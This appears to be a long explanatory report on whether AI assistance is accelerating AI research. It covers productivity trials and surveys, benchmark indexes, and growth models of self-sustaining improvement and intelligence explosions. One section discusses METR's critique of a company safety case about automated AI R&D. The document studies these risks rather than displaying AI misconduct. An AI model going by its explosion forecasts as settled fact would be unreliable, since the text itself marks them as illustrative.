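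How much agents can achieve depends on the part of the research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving how people prompt and run a finished model, because each idea is cheap to test. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, is harder for them because it's expensive to find out whether a change still works at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, but warn that some of these areas have limited room for improvement. For example, if a piece of chip code already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, AI labour can at most double its speed.

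Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that an agent in March 2026 could add about as much to a well-optimised problem as a professional could in a month, though elsewhere in the same essay they say a week. Both figures describe only one generation of AI models. In METR's experiment, the best agents went from no progress on NanoGPT to a gain of 1.5% in less than a year, and stronger models have come out since. The essay's model also assumes a fixed number of possible improvements, but human discoveries keep giving agents new work they can do. If people invent a new kind of network, for example, it needs fast code and tuned settings.

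### From test scores to real research

A clear score can make AI look more useful than it is. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The equivalent in research would be an experiment that runs correctly and produces a good number but nobody can build on.

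Before an AI agent can start, someone has to turn a vague problem into a task with a score. This can be most of the work in research, but tests leave it out. Tests also favour the skills that current training develops best, because companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Progress on tasks like these in tests may therefore be faster than progress on the rest of research.

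The human comparison can also be misleading, because METR's professionals see each problem for the first time. A "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the project might do it in much less. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore replace less than two hours of an experienced researcher's time.

Other features of tests make AI look less useful. An agent usually has to finish without help, and a single mistake can mean failure. Under these rules, OpenAI's agents might have failed many of the longer tasks that they completed after someone stepped in, even if they needed only a few words from a researcher. A company's own agents can also search its code, documents and past experiments, which self-contained tests deliberately leave out.

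Claude does better in Anthropic's own records than AI systems do in most tests. In May 2026, it succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and staff choose what to give Claude, presumably with some idea of what it can do. This choice makes the records a poor measure of Claude's general ability. Still, a sensible researcher would choose tasks for an unreliable assistant in the same way, so an agent that fails half of all possible tasks could still save people a lot of time on the other half.

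## Does AI assistance make AI progress faster?

An agent that fails half of all tasks can save people time only if they have a fair idea of which tasks to give it. The most direct way to test whether AI saves time is to randomly withhold it for some of people's work and compare how long the work takes. METR did this with software developers in early 2025.

### A trial with experienced developers

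*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code. Together they listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

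Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had forecast even larger cuts, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Because the developers chose their tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look faster just by producing more text. Earlier field studies found gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests, which can rise without people getting more done.

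Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, and the models are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured matters more, because much of the later evidence consists of people's beliefs.

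### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table shows each change in time as an uplift, so a task that takes half as long has an uplift of 2.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 1.32 |
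| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | 1.22 |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | 1.04 |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

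METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

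Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

Time also became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

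METR is considering other designs, but they also have drawbacks. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Making some developers work entirely without AI would also help, but more of them would refuse, and an effect would be harder to detect.

An AI company could run such a trial on its own researchers, but the better the agents get, the more research the company would lose by taking them away. If agents make a researcher three times as productive, that person would do only a third as much research in each month without them.

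### What people think they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, to estimate how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median estimate for speed was that the same tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. For value, the median estimate was that AI made their work overall 1.4 to 2 times as useful, depending on how the question was worded. On one of the value questions, respondents also gave a median estimate of 1.3 times for March 2025 and a median forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

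Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 gave a higher number. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

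There is good reason to distrust both surveys. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI gave them an uplift of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured uplift of 0.84. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, the true uplift would be about 1.3 rather than 2 in METR's survey, and about 2.7 rather than 4 in Anthropic's. The error may well have grown or shrunk since the trial. But the respondents' estimate of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what developers in the trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down.

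The people who answer may not be typical either. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI were probably more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

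The trend from 1.3 to 2 may be no more reliable than either number. A constant error would cancel out, but respondents gave their answers for all three years at once, so they may just have picked numbers that rose at a plausible rate. Asking the same people again in 2027, as METR would like to do, would test the trend better.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this by the time the person had actually spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and the person who ran the most agents in parallel had the highest. METR considers these ratios a soft upper bound on the true uplift. It had only 34 human estimates to check the model's estimates against, and the model's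 were usually too high. For one staff member, nearly half of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that the work a contributor merged in a day would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 1% of working days in the last quarter of 2025 and 8% in the second quarter of 2026. On three-quarters of days, though, the work would still have taken less than 12 hours. The largest gains therefore seem to be concentrated in a minority of days. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

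### Why more output need not mean more progress

All of these measures could be accurate and still greatly overstate the effect on AI progress. One reason is that people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheap. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of working time among tasks to get the most value from it. They distinguish three kinds of uplift:

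- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster the person can do the work they would have done without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more useful work they get done overall.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they can do the work they choose now that they have AI.

Uplift on old tasks is generally the smallest and uplift on new tasks the largest. A person who stuck to the old tasks would still gain the uplift on those, and switching to tasks that AI has sped up can only add to that gain. But many of those tasks weren't worth doing when they took longer, so the time saved on them overstates their value. Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks".

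For example, suppose AI doesn't help with a researcher's experiments but lets them build a website 30 times as fast. The researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website and 36 on experiments. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours (36 plus 120), which is an uplift of 3.9. But the uplift on old tasks is 1, and the uplift in value may be barely higher. A survey question about speed could record this person as nearly four times as productive.

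Anthropic partly guards against this in its poll by asking about projects people would have done anyway. But people can still do different tasks within the same project, such as running extra checks or making better charts.

Even without new tasks, the estimated uplift depends on whether the calculation starts from a working day with AI or one before AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times faster, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift is 2.5. If the researcher instead split an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings before AI arrived, that day's work would now take five hours, and the uplift would be 1.6.

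Large savings on a small part of the work add up to even less. METR (2026) examines an estimate for the whole economy in which people regularly use Claude for 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and finish those tasks in a fifth of the time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the gain in output is roughly

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 17\%$$

METR thinks even this is probably too high, because each "task" in the occupational data is a group of tasks, and Claude may help with only some of them.

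Another reason is that people have to check the extra output and decide what to do with it. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, which should relieve some of the pressure on human reviewers. When Anthropic tested the system on past claude.ai incidents, it found that the system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the system is useful, but it doesn't catch enough to replace human review. Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

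Code output has also risen sharply in the rest of the software industry. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, though the world's software has presumably not improved 14 times as fast.

Finally, labour is only one input to AI progress. Suppose research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to labour, and that half of AI progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 were right, methods would improve 1.18 to 1.41 times as fast. AI as a whole would improve only 1.09 to 1.21 times as fast, because computing power would grow no faster. These assumptions are illustrative, but the result explains how researchers could feel twice as productive while outsiders notice almost no change in how fast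 models improve.

### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind has tried to measure AI progress directly. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon uses a General Capability Index, which combines the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks into one scale. Over two years, the index rose steadily at about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored above this trend, but Google DeepMind did not attribute this to automation and found no significant acceleration overall.

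The index avoids the main problem with surveys, since nobody has to guess what they would have done without AI. It also counts improvements only once they reach a finished model, so extra code and unused tools don't raise it. During part of the same period, the share of Google's code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International. If writing code had been the main limit on progress, the index should eventually start rising faster.

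A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, credited recursive self-improvement with faster launches as well as better models. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. His claim can be true even if the index shows no acceleration, because AI might help a company test and release models sooner without making each month's research more productive. The four launches could also be versions of much the same work.

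The company also had different incentives for the two statements. An AI company gains commercially from appearing to improve quickly, whereas a safety report is more reassuring if AI R&D has not accelerated. The report is still the stronger evidence because it gives a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu's remark, at least as The News International reports it, doesn't quantify AI's contribution.

### Could a straight line hide an acceleration?

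Progress could easily have sped up slightly without a visible change in the index. Suppose AI assistance now speeds up progress by 21%, the top of the range in the earlier calculation, and that this effect built up evenly over the past 12 months. The index would then be only about 0.13 points above its old line, little more than a month of normal progress. A single unusually good or bad model could be further from the line than that. If progress had been twice as fast for six months, the index would be 0.6 points above the line, which would be much harder to miss. The steady line is therefore decent evidence against a large, sustained acceleration, but weak evidence against a modest one.

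The timing makes a recent acceleration even harder to see. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's AI R&D as late as February 2026, and a new method takes months of training and testing to reach a released model. Agents therefore contributed little to the research behind most of the models on a two-year trend line. If agents began to speed up research substantially in the summer of 2026, the effect might not show up clearly in released models until 2027.

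The answer also depends on what a point on the index means. A benchmark index has no natural unit like a metre or a second, so its designers have to decide how much harder one test is than another. Suppose each 0.1 points meant that models could do tasks 12% longer. A straight line would then mean that task length doubled about every six months, which most people would call very fast growth. The same models would follow a straight line on the index and a steep curve on a chart of task length.

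Another index gives a different impression of the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Gemini 4 Argon a score of 53. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30. Much of this gain may be Google catching up, since Argon only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gain doesn't show that the best models are improving faster.

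Anthropic argues that AI progress is speeding up. It points out that time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. On a logarithmic scale, that makes the trend line 75% steeper, and a good index of AI capabilities should detect the change.

But METR's faster trend dates from 2023, before Google DeepMind's two-year line begins. Both companies could be right if progress sped up around 2023 or 2024 and has stayed at that faster rate since.

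This timing is evidence against the idea that AI research assistance caused the speed-up. In 2023, AI researchers were using chatbots to write short pieces of code and copying the results into their editors by hand. Other factors, such as higher spending or new training methods, probably caused most of the speed-up. AI assistance may be helping to sustain the faster trend now, but we can't tell from the trend alone.

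AI assistance can contribute to research even when progress looks steady, because ideas may be getting harder to find and progress might have slowed without it. A company that does 20% more research but needs 20% more research for each improvement will progress at the same rate as before. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to know how fast AI would have improved without AI assistance, which no index can measure.

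### Acceleration before full automation

How much AI speeds up AI research affects how companies judge the risks of their models. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR reviewed the argument and objected that it missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI R&D was fully automated.

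A safety case that depends on showing that a model can't replace researchers has a serious gap, because AI can speed up research without replacing them. If people at an AI company still chose every experiment but agents let them get through the work twice as fast, the company might reach a dangerous capability well before it planned to. It would then have less time to prepare safeguards, even though its AI would fail any test of full automation.

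METR also thought Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the questions offered too few possible answers, and earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

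It agreed in the end because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. Relying on this evidence was reasonable for a model that people had been using for some time, but the same evidence would be much less reassuring for a new model that a company uses internally before anyone outside has access, when there is no public record to check.

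METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, along with other indicators that could give earlier warning. Anthropic polled 130 people in March, up from fewer than 20 in its earlier staff surveys. But a larger sample doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. METR also suggested asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, since they may judge the gains more accurately than the researchers who use the tools.

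## When would the feedback sustain itself?

Surveys and trials can measure how much AI speeds up research this year, but not whether next year's AI will speed it up more, because the remaining problems may get harder as AI gets better. Researchers use growth models to work out whether the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty over many rounds of improvement.

### The law of motion

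Most of the models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of AI technology, which can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ rises. $R$ is total research output, as in the task model, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort, as it does in the estimates of the AI labour pool. When $\lambda$ is one, doubling the amount of research doubles the pace of progress, and when it is below one, the pace less than doubles.

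The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by $A$:

$$g = \frac{\delta R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is positive, the same amount of research produces slower percentage growth as technology improves. For example, suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal one and a team of constant size doubles efficiency in a year. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. For efficiency to keep doubling every year, the team has to double every year too.

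Each idea can be found only once, and Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Other fields have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research.

### Full automation

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a better algorithm lets each chip run twice as many AI researchers, research output is proportional to efficiency, so $R = KA$, where $K$ is inference compute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces what this substitution does to Jones's equation. The growth rate becomes

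$$g = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate of $A$ rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort, $r$, so progress accelerates only if $r$ is above one.

This ratio matches the definition of $r$ as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. When $\lambda$ is one, the law of motion implies that each unit of research adds the same amount to $A^{\beta}$. After a long period of research, doubling the cumulative total therefore doubles $A^{\beta}$, so $A$ doubles $1/\beta$ times. For instance, if $\beta$ is 0.5, $A$ quadruples, which is two doublings, so $r$ is 2.

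The same fact gives the time between doublings. Each doubling of $A$ needs $2^{\beta}$, or $2^{1/r}$, times as much research as the last, and the AI workforce doing it is twice as large. Each doubling of the workforce therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. This factor is 0.89 when $r$ is 1.2 and 1.19 when $r$ is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

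| $r$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

When $r$ is just above one, the acceleration is gentle at first, and duplicated effort makes it gentler. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $r$ still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times.

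Even if $r$ is below one and progress doesn't keep accelerating, it could still be dramatic over the next few years. Full automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce at once, shortening the first doubling of AI's efficiency from 12 months to one. With $r$ at 0.8, each doubling would still take longer than the last, but ten doublings would take about two years and make AI a thousand times as efficient.

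In this model, $A$ measures how cheaply AI can do research and doesn't directly measure its intelligence. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that brought greater gains.

### Infinity and other limits

With $r$ at 1.2, the doubling times in the table add up to about nine years, even over infinitely many doublings. Under the equation, efficiency would therefore pass every finite level within about nine years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the equation could accurately describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over.

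Ord also argues that a singularity is harder to reach than the equation implies, because AI improves in steps. A new model has to exist before it can help to build the next one. If the length of this cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, never falls below a week, at most 52 cycles fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total improvement in a year is finite.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AI keeps doubling the speed of the computers it runs on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there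 would be no singularity.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord expects that research cycles would get shorter as AI took over, and that growth would speed up as they did. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth might continue at a very high but steady rate, then level off as improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much weaker claim, and it is consistent with Ord's argument as long as cycles keep getting shorter or each cycle adds a larger percentage than the last.

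The derivation of $r$ also assumes that $\lambda$ does not depend on the number of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. At any moment, people or AI systems can usefully do only so much research in parallel.

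Better tools can raise this limit. For example, software that coordinates a team of agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and the outcome of full automation in his model depends on how fast it improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds and an $r$ above one leads to an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
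- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An $r$ below one still rules out an explosion in Trammell's model, but an $r$ above one no longer guarantees one. Past data can't settle the matter, because no field's research workforce has ever grown as fast as a pool of AI labour might. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log. Trammell expects this to raise the limit greatly, but only once. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

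### Partial automation

As long as people still do some of the research, a second condition applies. The task model limits research output to the smaller of the total supply of labour, $L + X$, and the human ceiling, $L/(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$. For growth to keep accelerating, both limits must rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Suppose that each 1% rise in $A$ increases AI labour by $\eta$ percent and shrinks the human-only share by $\mu$ percent, while the number of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Acceleration sustains itself if and only if

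$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

When $A$ measures the efficiency of running AI researchers, $\eta$ is one, so the efficiency condition, on the left, is the same as $r > 1$. The capability condition, on the right, is easier to meet when tasks substitute for each other more readily (a higher $\sigma$), because the ceiling then rises faster as the human-only share shrinks.

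Some made-up numbers show why a company needs both. Let $\lambda$ and $\beta$ be 1 and $\sigma$ be 0.5, so research has to more than double each time $A$ doubles. The table shows how each quantity changes with each doubling.

| Type of progress | AI labour | Human-only share | Ceiling | Growth rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheaper AI | × 4 | × 0.75 | × 1.78 | Falls by 11% |
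| Mostly broader AI | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | × 4 | Falls by 25% |
| Both | × 2.2 | × 0.65 | × 2.37 | Rises by 10% |

When AI mainly becomes more efficient to run, the company soon has far more AI labour than it can use, and progress depends on the tasks people still do. When AI mainly learns new tasks, the company has too little AI labour, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The number of AI researchers then grows too slowly to make up for problems getting harder. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they add AI researchers when the stock of chips is fixed.

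The long-run result can take a while to appear. Suppose the company whose AI mostly gets cheaper starts with half its tasks automated and as much AI labour as human labour. Its growth rate rises by about 15% over the first three doublings, because extra AI labour is still useful, but then starts to fall, and after six doublings it is lower than at the start. Acceleration over several generations of AI is therefore weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

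Neither condition requires full automation. In the last row of the table, a human-only share that starts at 50% is still about 0.7% after ten doublings, and never reaches zero. Progress can keep accelerating because the same staff concentrate on fewer tasks and so get more done on each. Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since slow progress on essential tasks holds back everything else. Tadepalli finds that those tasks needn't disappear, provided their share shrinks fast enough.

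The result depends on the share of tasks that need people shrinking at a steady rate forever. If that share never fell below 2%, the ceiling would eventually stop rising and the acceleration would end. But with $\sigma$ at 0.5, that ceiling would be 2,500 times what the staff could do alone, so the acceleration could last a long time. The result also assumes, more doubtfully, that thousands of people could work productively on the last fraction of a percent of the tasks.

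Tadepalli also counts better work on an automated task as more AI labour. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count as a larger workforce on that one task, so the analysis leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven mainly by superhuman judgement.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions about tasks. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow is an elasticity. To get the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Then they add the loops together, and acceleration sustains itself if the total is above one. In their basic model the condition is

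$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\dot A$ is short for $dA/dt$ and $C$ is the capability of AI models. The term $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which is $1-\beta$ in Jones's equation. The product is the loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms.

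The threshold is one because the percentage growth rate is the pace of improvement divided by the existing level. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop through capability has elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4. The total is then 0.7, so when algorithmic efficiency improves by 10%, the absolute pace of improvement rises by only about 7% and the growth rate falls by about 3%. If the total were exactly one, the pace would also rise by 10%, so the growth rate would stay constant and growth would be exponential.

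In the fully automated model, the total is $1-\beta+\lambda$, which is above one whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The general condition therefore includes $r > 1$ as a special case. It can also be written as

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. This form shows why an $r$ above one isn't enough while people still do much of the work. Suppose $r$ is 1.2 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 1% more capable, but this adds only 0.3% to research effort. The product is 0.36. For acceleration to sustain itself, $r$ would have to be above 3.3.

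The elasticities describe the present and can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI helps with some parts of model development much more than others. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. The spurt then ends unless AI becomes able to improve the other process.

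The loop also needs only the skills useful for AI research. If AI became much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate even if economic growth did not.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold, a "recursive reproduction number" much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It equals the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, a small improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations, and when it is below one, the effect dies out. Only feedback that survives the whole development process counts, so if agents write better training code but reviewers reject it or nobody has time to test it, the improvement is lost.

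In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and staff speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number. A company that spends enough can improve its models very quickly even while its number is below one, and a company whose number has just risen above one may at first look no different from before. A benchmark trend such as Google DeepMind's isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

The length of a development cycle limits how fast the effect can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however much research the company does. The reproduction number can fall below one again as a line of research runs out of good ideas, although a major discovery might raise it.

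### Software, hardware and the wider economy

The analysis so far assumes that the stock of chips is fixed and that AI improves only its own software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also helps the others. Better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, because an economy that produces more can pay for more chips and research.

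These links can sustain an acceleration that no sector could sustain alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software research by 0.7% and the pace of chip research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip research by 0.7% and the pace of software research by 0.4%. If only software improves by 1%, the pace of software research rises by less than 1%, so growth slows down. If both improve by 1%, the pace of research in each rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds up.

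With more sectors, or links of unequal strength, the calculation uses a table of elasticities. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is the percentage by which the pace of progress in sector $i$ rises when the level of sector $j$ rises by 1%. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, acceleration sustains itself when

$$\rho(M) > 1$$

where $\rho(M)$ is the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops. In the example, it is 1.1. For two sectors that would each slow down alone, the condition simplifies to

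$$M_{12}M_{21} > (1-M_{11})(1-M_{22})$$

The left side measures the strength of the links between the sectors, and the right side measures how far each sector falls short by itself. Here the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.09.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, uses estimates from past research to work out what the model implies. In the model, whether the feedback sustains itself depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

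| Share of tasks automated | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | The long-run growth rate doubles |
| 13% in every sector | The economy reaches the threshold for explosive growth |
| All of software research and 5% in other sectors | A singularity within six years |

The results for 13% and 8% are so close because gains pass around the loops repeatedly. If the loops return half of every gain, the total is twice the original gain. If they return nine-tenths, it is ten times the original, and if they return all of it, there is no limit. Automating a task in chip research does several times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods and services, because ideas have run out more slowly in chip research than elsewhere.

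The 13% threshold refers to tasks in which AI replaces people completely, and in the model companies can increase AI labour simply by investing more. The threshold isn't directly comparable to the 11% of tasks for which people already use Claude regularly, in the estimate that METR examined, because those people are still doing the tasks with Claude's help.

The low threshold also depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means a shortage of human work never becomes a bottleneck. With an elasticity below one, each addition to a large AI workforce would be worth less, and growth could trail off. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible in this case if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, a condition much like Tadepalli's capability condition. The 13% figure is therefore better read as the threshold for an economy without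 bottlenecks than as a forecast for the real one.

The six-year simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues call it an illustrative calculation. Even in the model, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. Chip production grows in these simulations, so they don't show a software intelligence explosion. A company with weak software feedback could still be part of an acceleration, because its revenue pays for more chips.

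Links between companies work the same way as links between sectors. Burtsev shows that a group of AI companies can have a combined reproduction number above one even if every company's own number is below one. An advance at one company may improve the tools at another through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs, and some of the benefit then returns to the first company. Measurements from a single company could therefore understate the feedback across the industry.

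### Why Good's argument is incomplete

I. J. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines must set off an explosion needs none of these numbers.

Good's argument lacks a necessary premise, that machines get better at design faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. In the fully automated model, this means that $r$ is above one. With $r$ at 0.8, every generation is better than the last, as Good said, but progress keeps slowing down. The total improvement could even have a limit. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next improves on that by 5%, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first.

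Good might reply that the difficulty of past research is a poor guide, because a machine far more intelligent than people would find ideas that they never could. This is a reasonable objection to applying today's estimates of $r$ to such a machine, and it makes the missing premise more plausible. But a more intelligent machine would also start from more advanced technology, where the easier improvements have already been made, and the argument gives no reason to expect that its extra ability would always be enough to make up for this.

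In Tadepalli's model, progress can also keep speeding up before the machine Good described exists, while AI still can't do some of the tasks that people do.

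## How strong is the feedback, by the available estimates?

Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration depends largely on $r$, the returns to research effort. Under full automation, the threshold is $r = 1$, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. The estimates differ partly because researchers studied different kinds of software, but mostly because nobody has good measurements of research effort or efficiency.

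### From growth rates to r

The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

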